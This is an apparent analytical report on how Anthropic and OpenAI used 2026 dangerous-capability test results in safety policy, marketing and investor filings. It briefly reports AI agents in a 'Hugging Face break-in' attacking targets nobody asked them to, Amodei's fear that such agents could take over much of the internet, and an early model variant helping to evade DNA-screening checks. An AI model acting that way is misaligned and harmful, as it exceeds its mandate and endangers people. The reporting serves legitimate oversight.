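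The main argument against the change is that people relied on the old promise. Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He thinks the policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should be held to account for having made the promise. Mowshowitz similarly prefers that Anthropic drop the promise openly rather than break it quietly, but he expects the change to make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's commitments.

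Mowshowitz also objects that the new policy lets Anthropic cross a line first. The old exception applied when another company had crossed it or was about to, and Anthropic's own contribution to the danger was small. This is a good objection, because the fear of falling behind careless rivals is a much better reason to follow them than to go ahead of them. Version 3 does have a commitment for when Anthropic leads, but it applies only if the company has clear evidence that nobody else is close. Anthropic will rarely have that evidence if the leading developers are only a few months apart.

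### AI research as a danger and a goal

The firmest remaining commitments depend on automated AI research, so it matters how Anthropic measures that capability. A model that could do the work of AI researchers might improve its successors faster than people could make them safe, and every other dangerous capability would arrive sooner. The capability is awkward for a safety policy because it would also be extremely valuable to the company that owned the model. Anthropic has been trying to build a model that is good at AI research, whereas it has no commercial reason to want one that is good at designing pathogens.

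When Anthropic introduced the threshold in October 2024, it covered AI that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic has reworded it four times since. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, with the lower level covering automation of entry-level researchers' work. In February 2026 it changed the threshold to a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The current version has the two alternative conditions described earlier: full replacement of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

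Because progress in AI compounds, meeting the doubling condition means squaring the usual yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double speed, a single year would have to bring about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The company compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research, measured over at least three generations of models.

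Doubling researchers' output would not be enough to double the speed of research, because researchers also need chips and must wait for experiments to finish. According to Anthropic figures cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the company's typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. Yet in its August risk report, Anthropic judged that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, The Next Web reported.

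In September Anthropic published another measure, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The rise within six months is more striking than the level. The estimate calls for some caution because it used ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it is hard to convert into a speed-up. If Claude did its 26% instantly and made no difference to the rest, the whole would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if the slowest steps are among those it does not lead.

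### What METR's time horizons add

METR's time horizons come from outside the company and cover models from several developers. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the paper public models reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

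The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical skilled workers. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

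Research also involves judgement that nobody can score automatically, such as deciding which question to pursue. METR tested models on some tasks of this kind. Its staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but these weaknesses are evidence that the models could not yet replace a whole research staff.

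They are less relevant to the doubling condition, which a developer could meet while people still chose all the research questions. METR's separate study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is more relevant. According to Newsroom America, it suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of progress there. METR cautioned that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Within days, Anthropic described the threshold as met in its stock market filing.

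Meeting it did not require Anthropic to stop. The company's plan for that point is to pursue ambitious security projects, keep complete logs of its AI development, systematically check how its models behave, get better at trying to break its own safeguards, and write risk reports that outsiders review. Anthropic recommends much more for the whole industry, including security that could withstand malicious employees with the highest levels of access.

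### The delay of November 2026

By then, Dario Amodei had begun to argue for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face break-in, a group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

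He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that researchers could learn this from current models, so an extra year or two would be well spent. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to act alone only on the proposal for outside evaluators.

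The second essay, on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

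Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. A test result could still have prompted it, but the passage announcing the delay mentions only a decision to require a higher standard before training the next generation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes that passage in full.

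Some circumstantial evidence suggests that capability results contributed to the delay. Anthropic began describing the automated research threshold as met in its filing in the same month that pretraining was due to start. At that threshold, its policy calls for stronger security and better evidence about its models' goals, which closely matches what Amodei wanted the time for. Two months before the filing changed, he had named faster AI research as a reason to slow down. But nobody has publicly connected the delay to a particular evaluation, so it is not a documented case of a result stopping training.

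Some readers doubted that the delay slowed Anthropic much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, someone would probably blow the whistle. A third pointed to the transfer of researchers, which is harder to explain as routine. Outsiders cannot check how much the delay slowed Anthropic without knowing its original schedule.

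### How much time would this gain?

As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei suggested that a law should initially set this period at 60 to 90 days. The rule is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next, and to give people time to examine a model before it is used to develop others.

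The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the pretraining delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is probably small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and existing models until the pretraining run begins.

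Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while Lifland was estimating how much later the danger would come. A company can lose a good part of its lead through a delay that postpones the danger only slightly.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, because it would delay each new model. Lifland estimates that a sustained wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. All of these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. Those for the longer wait also assume that, from January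 2027, the rule applies to every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Anthropic's experiment covers only models that advance the frontier, and the company decides which ones do.

Lifland supports waiting periods but disagrees with Amodei about thresholds. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training or use of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. He argues that the science of risk assessment is too weak for officials to avoid contested judgement calls. He would still give governments the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust the companies. Amodei hopes that a slowdown of a year or two would achieve a great deal, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, which would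 require an agreement with China.

Anthropic's research threshold supports Lifland's point about judgement calls. The company has kept changing the definition, and METR found in its November study that much of the evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way. An inspector could check compliance with a cap on computing power without deciding what a model can do. But a cap would hold back a developer with excellent safeguards as much as a careless one, and companies could still make progress under it by finding more efficient methods.

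## How do results reach customers and investors?

Developers usually publish a launch post for customers on the same day as the system card. Anthropic did so with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Journalists and analysts repeat some of the results. A developer that wants to sell shares to the public must also describe its models in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

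Three kinds of claim get mixed together on the way:

- **Dangerous-capability results**, such as evidence that a model can write working cyberattacks. Repeating one of these to customers or investors is reuse in the strict sense.
- **General capability claims**, such as a higher score on legal work. No decision about safeguards depended on that score, so advertising it is ordinary marketing.
- **Claims to be careful**, such as a statement that the company tested a model thoroughly. These may help sales too, but they concern the company's conduct or the model's behaviour.

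When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it presented the model as the world's most intelligent and aligned, and as state-of-the-art in software engineering, science and cybersecurity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Astra had also just become the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that, in expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them. The rating and the sales claim concern the same ability but may rest on different tests, since the claim compares Astra with rival models and the rating judges what an attacker could do.

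### Launch posts beside system cards

The table shows how Anthropic and OpenAI presented three dangerous subjects in their November releases. The Anthropic rows come from the company's launch post for Fable and Mythos 5.2 and Mowshowitz's section-by-section commentary on the system card. The OpenAI rows come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and a summary of the launch claims in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

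| Release and subject | In the launch post | In the system card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 5.2, cybersecurity | A heading between coding and science; vetted organisations can apply for the version with looser safeguards | A separate chapter after the tests required by the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Claude 5.2, biology | No heading; biology safeguards are a reason Fable can go to everyone, and biomedical researchers can apply for Mythos | "Biological threats", including the team exercises used to judge the novel-weapons threshold |
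| Claude 5.2, automated AI research | No heading; coding has one | An assessment against the research threshold, with a report by METR |
| GPT-6.2, cybersecurity | "Cybersecurity capabilities", between code style and safety | Tests that inform the assessment of "Critical" capability |
| GPT-6.2, biology | No heading; OpenAI calls Astra the best model for scientists | Separate tests for "High" and "Critical" capability |
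| GPT-6.2, AI self-improvement | No heading; cleaner code has one | Tests for "High" capability |

Cybersecurity is the only one of the three subjects with a heading in both launch posts, probably because the dangerous skill, finding flaws in software, has so many legitimate buyers. Companies need to find the flaws in their software before they can fix them, and attackers need to find them too.

Anthropic already sells its models' skill at finding software flaws as a product. In its September system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 clearly outperformed Claude Opus 5 on four tests of finding or exploiting such flaws: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Mythos 5.1 also runs Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. Every Claude Enterprise customer can use it. Anthropic used the test results to justify a wider safety margin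 in Fable's filters, but a customer choosing a security scanner could reasonably treat the same results as evidence of quality.

Biology is less straightforward because nobody openly sells help with pathogens, but many companies want help with proteins. The September card reports biology tests of Mythos 5.1 in two places. For its novel-weapons assessment, Anthropic had the model design RNA sequences and predict how well modified virus shells would package their contents. More than 170 pages later, a chapter on general capabilities reports that the model led on most of Anthropic's life-science benchmarks, including protein design and organic chemistry.

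Anthropic has good reasons to keep the two sets apart, since it chose the first to match a threat scenario. But the skills overlap, and a reader cannot easily tell why designing RNA is a sign of possible danger while designing proteins is a sign of progress. In a borderline case, whether readers see a score as a sign of danger or of progress depends largely on which chapter the company puts it in. Advertising the results would count as reuse in the strict sense only for the tests in the weapons assessment.

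Claims about scientific ability that help sell a model can differ widely from findings about its biological risk, as two accounts of GPT-6.2 Astra show. Newsroom America reported that OpenAI claimed a new high on the Vals Science Index, which tests whether models can interpret real biological data and run experiments to work out how a simulated system behaves. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra scored 9 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. SecureBio, the non-profit that helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, examined the model before release for abilities that would help someone misuse biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up.

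Both accounts can be true, because a model may get better at analysing data without getting better at the tasks that matter for a weapon. SecureBio's models may also have already been scoring close to the maximum on its tests. A customer who saw only the first account might think that biological risk had risen sharply, and a regulator who saw only the second might miss a real gain in scientific ability.

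SecureBio considered a different finding more important. It tested an early variant of Astra with the outer filters switched off, asking for help evading the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. The variant rarely refused, unlike earlier OpenAI models tested the same way. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every time. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw would have mattered only if the filters failed. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch, and published its summary on 2 December.

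### Safeguards in the sales figures

A safeguard can also change a model's score on tests unrelated to danger. Anthropic first sold a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, to the general public in June 2026, with a filter that passed risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If the filter wrongly flags a harmless programming task, the customer gets the weaker model's work.

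paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post on Fable 5.1, put a number on this. Anthropic had listed Fable 5.1 and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 in one benchmark table for the first time. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line, and Anthropic attributed the gap in a footnote to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In July many users had thought that Fable 5 had become less intelligent, and according to paddo it took an outside benchmarking company to show that the filter was sending the hardest tasks to Opus.

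The footnote was useful to customers because most of them can buy only Fable. If Anthropic had published only the Mythos score, it would have advertised performance that most customers could not get. Rivals can also use the gap. When OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, it noted that Fable's result left out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

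Anthropic also used its safety testing to introduce Fable 5. The launch post included a chart of how often Anthropic's models misbehaved in automated tests and referred readers to the relevant part of the system card, followed immediately by praise from early customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) repeated Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 beat OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models on every benchmark. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios about the safety evaluations and the attempts to break the model.

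These statements claim that the developer is careful, and the chart is about the model's behaviour, so neither strictly reuses a dangerous-capability result. They still have commercial value. For example, a bank that wants to let a model work in its systems has good reason to ask how often the model deceives its users.

### What journalists pass on

Coverage of the same launch varies with the readership. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026), written for a consumer technology site, led with speed, price and coding. It mentioned safeguards mainly to explain why anyone could use Fable but only authorised organisations could use Mythos. Two months earlier, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026), written for readers interested in security, presented a dangerous-capability test result as the main news about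 GPT-6 Astra.

A warning like that advertises the model to some readers, whether or not the company intended it to. A security team that reads that a model can break into well-defended software also learns that the model may be good at testing the team's own defences. Critics have accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Claude Mythos Preview for this reason, and the next section examines that dispute.

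Some of the most impressive results come from outside the company. On 1 December the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its test, Zero Energy, simulates a company network. Experts had reviewed the network's security design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The model has to find a route in and exploit it without human help. On 2 December, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

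AISI ran the test with cyber safeguards disabled and stated that the results do not reflect what the model does in public use. Constantin's article mentions the disabled safeguards in its summary but not in its headline. Testing without safeguards suits a release decision, but someone deciding whether to buy the public version needs a test with them on, because the safeguards may block the work described in the headline.

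AISI also had no product to sell, so its independent result is better evidence than a developer's own. OpenAI gains from it commercially without having to advertise it. Counting only the claims in launch posts would therefore understate how much dangerous-capability testing helps sell models.

### SWE-bench Verified, from safety test to selling point

SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, is the best-documented case of a test moving from safety work into marketing. Academic researchers created the original SWE-bench in 2023 from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a description of a real bug and the code that contains it. The model has to write a fix without seeing the checks used to grade it. Some checks fail before the bug is fixed and should pass afterwards, while others make sure that the fix has not broken anything else.

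OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains why OpenAI wanted this test for its safety programme. Its Preparedness Framework then had a risk category for models that can act on their own, and completing software tasks alone was a key part of that category's "Medium" level. OpenAI suspected that the original SWE-bench made models look weaker than they were, because some tasks were impossible. In one example, a correct repair failed unless it also produced a warning message whose exact wording the model could not have known.

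OpenAI asked 93 Python developers to examine 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task, and dropped any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for checks that might reject a correct fix. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks in total and selected 500 of the rest. In its announcement, OpenAI thanked its Preparedness team for supporting the work, so the improved test came out of the company's preparedness effort, although the original did not.

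GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, had solved 16% of the original tasks with the best freely available supporting software. It solved 33.2% of the verified ones. To address the suspicion that it had simply made the test easier, OpenAI compared scores on tasks of similar difficulty. Scores had risen within each difficulty group, as one would expect from removing impossible tasks. If OpenAI had only swapped hard tasks for easy ones, those scores would have stayed about the same.

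OpenAI had genuine scientific reasons for a change that doubled its model's score. In this case, the correction served both safety and marketing, because a safety team needs to know the most a model can do and a sales team is happy to publish a higher number.

SWE-bench Verified became a standard figure in launches across the industry, according to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the February post in which OpenAI gave up the test. When OpenAI published its scores, it was reusing a safety result in a fairly strict sense, because it tracked the same ability under its safety framework. A rival that used the test only to compare coding models was advertising a general capability.

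OpenAI gave two reasons for stopping. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, which made up about 27.6% of the test. At least 59.4% of these tasks, or about 16% of the whole test, had checks that rejected working repairs. A model that wrote only good code and had no inside knowledge of the checks might therefore have struggled to score much above 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

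The other reason was that models had seen the tasks and solutions in training, which OpenAI compared to giving students the exam questions and answers in advance. OpenAI had warned of this in 2024, because the tasks came from public websites that developers also use for training data. By 2026, readers could not tell from a higher score alone whether a model had become better at programming or had memorized more of the solutions.

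OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that test too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI wrote in the audit that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases and affect research priorities. Developers rarely acknowledge that the same coding scores inform both safety decisions and the choice of what to work on next. OpenAI also published the scores with each release, so an error in the test can mislead anyone who relies on them, including the company's own safety staff.

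### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US law requires for a stock market listing. The company can amend this draft until the SEC declares it effective.

Anthropic states its commitment to safety on the cover page, where it describes itself as a public benefit corporation. This type of company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. On most other matters put to shareholders, a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes.

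In these statements, the company claims to be careful, but an investor can check its voting rules more easily than its intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the full text that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He regards the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The filing's most important passages on capabilities concern AI that helps to build its successors, which the filing calls "closing the loop". Mowshowitz reads this as the core of the business plan and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. An investor who believes the plan should therefore hope that Anthropic soon crosses the automated research threshold in its own safety policy.

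Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures show that the company relies heavily on its own product, which is a strong recommendation to customers. The code share is a claim about general capability, and both figures are much weaker evidence of dangerous research ability, because engineers still direct and review the work and more code does not speed up research in proportion.

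Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold and later that it "has met" it, which is reuse in the strict sense. According to Mowshowitz, METR's November estimate was that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. The lower figure is close to the doubling in the threshold. The system card for Mythos 5.2 still did not count the threshold as crossed, so for at least a short time customers and investors may have been given opposite answers about whether Anthropic had met it.

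### Why a company warns its own investors

Anthropic spent about 90 pages of its SEC filing on risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Among the usual warnings, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). People who think AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful might see this as another example.

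The law gives a simpler explanation. SEC rules require a company to describe the main risks of investing in it. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. Anthropic's leaders have said for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so leaving this out of the filing would have been legally dangerous, whether or not the warning helped sell shares.

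The law may also explain the change from "may imminently meet" to "has met". In a 2021 case about a privacy flaw at Google, a US appeals court allowed investors to pursue the claim that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had misled them by describing a risk as hypothetical after it had materialised. A company that believes it has crossed a threshold therefore has good reason to stop describing this as only a possibility. Anthropic may also have wanted to tell investors that its plan was working, and the wording alone cannot show which motive mattered more.

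The same rules make a warning weak evidence that a company is concerned. If investors later lose money, the company can point to the warning, so it has a reason to list even dangers it considers remote. Details that aren't needed for legal protection, such as what the company would give up to avoid the danger, tell a reader more.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing played the danger down, mentioned the threat to humanity only briefly, tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company, and understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic had an incentive to avoid dramatic claims about danger in the filing, at least beyond the legal minimum. That would be some evidence against the view that such warnings are mainly promotion, though Anthropic might talk about danger differently to customers.

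### What delay costs, and what a share price can show

Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unilaterally. Five weeks later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next pretraining run by about six weeks. An investor who had relied on his reading would have been wrong, though the delay was short.

Anthropic's revenue gives an idea of how much it could lose by holding a model back. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing by the company's standards. He mainly blamed Anthropic's models for falling behind in practical use, since people had disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned customers' concerns about how Fable retains data, and others blamed the season. If the main explanation is right, a few months with a weaker model can cost a developer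 billions of dollars in sales. A developer that pauses new releases can still sell its old models, so its loss depends mostly on what rivals release in the meantime.

Financial analysts treat safety largely as a question of who controls the company. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, scored Anthropic 8.0 for governance and expected the filing to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range for any item on its scorecard. It wanted to know whether the founders would have control and whether the Trust would keep its status. According to the filing's cover page, the answer to both questions was mostly yes. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to balance profit against a public purpose could lead some investors to value the shares less. On that view, a reputation for caution may put off investors while attracting customers.

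Anthropic's shares were not publicly traded when it filed, so Mowshowitz used prediction markets, where people bet on future events, as a rough substitute. He estimated that the company's value fell by about 4% on the third-quarter results. He thought the fall was small because people already knew that the company had had a difficult few months. Even very bad news can move prices only slightly if everyone expected it.

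A one-day price move after the training delay would be even harder to interpret. Amodei announced the delay alongside a pause in general releases and a call for new laws. An investor might have sold because of lost revenue, or bought because regulation would slow Anthropic's rivals. Prices across the technology sector also move every day for unrelated reasons. To isolate the effect of a safety decision, an analyst would have to subtract the price moves of similar companies and study many such announcements, but developers have made very few. Even then, the result would reflect how investors expected the decision to affect profits, not whether the tests behind it were sound.

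## How were the results for Claude Mythos Preview used?

Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release mainly because of its hacking ability. Over the next two months, the company used the model's test results to decide who could use it, to attract partners, and to plan the filters for a public successor. The US government then restricted that successor in a dispute over whether the filters worked. Anthropic was raising money and preparing to sell shares during the same months.

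| Date in 2026 | The models | The business |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes its results and gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview | Those organisations get up to $100 million of free use |
| 28 May | Anthropic says all customers will get models of this class within weeks | Funding round at a $965 billion valuation |
| 1 June | | Confidential draft of the stock market filing |
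| 2 June | Anthropic opens access to about 150 more organisations | |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 goes on general sale | Fable 5 costs twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 12 June | US export controls lead Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Sales of both models stop |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Sales resume |

### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic saw early signs of a large jump in abilities while it was still training Claude Mythos Preview. It therefore spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely on 24 February. The company had never done such a review before.

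In the system card of 7 April, Anthropic reported three hacking tests. The first, Cybench, consists of puzzles from hacking competitions. Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic used, on all 10 attempts at each, so the test could no longer measure further improvement. In CyberGym, a model reads a short description of a known flaw in real software and has to trigger it. Mythos Preview triggered 83% of 1,507 flaws on the first attempt, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best earlier model.

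The third test measured the ability to write exploits, which are programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and five attempts at each, or 250 in total. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 181 working exploits, a success rate of about 72%. Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

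The 72% came from a test that left out several of the browser's normal defences, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, full success fell to 4.4%, though the model still did better than its predecessors. Mythos Preview was therefore very good at identifying and using the most exploitable flaws, but much less reliable without them.

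In another test, which did not depend on those two flaws, Anthropic ran models on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst failure they caused on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which ran these tests, also searched for unknown flaws in software that people use. The team reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% had not yet been fixed, so the team withheld the details, and outsiders had to take most of the claim on trust. It did publish digital fingerprints of some findings, which would let it prove later that it had them in April. Contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity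 rating in 89% of cases.

External testers found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would have taken an expert over 10 hours. But the network had no active defences, and the model failed in a simulation of industrial equipment. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the model was a step up in AI cyber capabilities, which were already improving quickly. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks alone.

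### Access for defenders first

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to restrict the model. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk under the policy remained low. The best-known case of a developer holding back a model because of test results was therefore voluntary.

A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that Anthropic was late to publish the risk analysis that the policy did require. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks when the system card appeared.

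Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first, so that they could fix flaws before other developers released something similar. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later named the model's skill at developing exploits as a primary motivation for this. Its ability to combine several small steps into a complete attack worried them most.

The programme for defenders was called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests but relied on its choice of partners to prevent misuse. It did not block suspicious requests, because a filter that stopped attackers would also have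 stopped much of the partners' work.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated, five times the price of Claude Opus. The announcement also included the CyberGym comparison from the system card. This is reuse in the strict sense, because a result that helped justify the restriction was also part of the case for joining the programme.

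By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company opened the programme to about 150 more organisations.

The results had much less visible effect on scaling. Anthropic concluded in the system card that Mythos Preview had not crossed the automated research threshold, but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. No public document shows that the hacking results slowed development of the next model. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking.

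### The funding round and the draft filing

Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion at the end of May, when the company raised $65 billion. *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (Nolan, 2026) listed the debut of Mythos among the reasons for the company's momentum, along with a surge in consumer users and the spread of its programming tool, Claude Code.

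In its own announcement of the round, Anthropic (2026) did not mention Mythos. It emphasised annualised revenue, which had grown from about $10 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion. Nearly all of that revenue must have come from models that anyone could buy, and its growth could explain a much higher valuation without Mythos. Investors may still have paid more because they expected Mythos to go on sale soon. Anthropic promised this in its launch post for Claude Opus 4.8, published the same day it announced the round.

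Anthropic then submitted its draft S-1 on Monday 1 June, according to Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. A company can submit a draft confidentially so that regulators can comment before investors read it. In a short notice, Anthropic said only that it had submitted the draft and had not set a price or number of shares. The public could not see what the company was telling regulators about Mythos until it filed publicly in October.

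### Claude Fable 5 and its filters

In April, Anthropic said it would offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, but it did not say how good the safeguards had to be. On 9 June it declared them good enough and released a new model in two forms: Fable 5 for everyone, and Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters, for Glasswing partners.

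Fable's filters passed risky requests to the older Opus 4.8, including attempts to copy Fable by training another model on its answers. Anthropic told users each time this happened and reported that it affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic had deliberately made the filters too broad to release Fable sooner, and most biology questions went to Opus.

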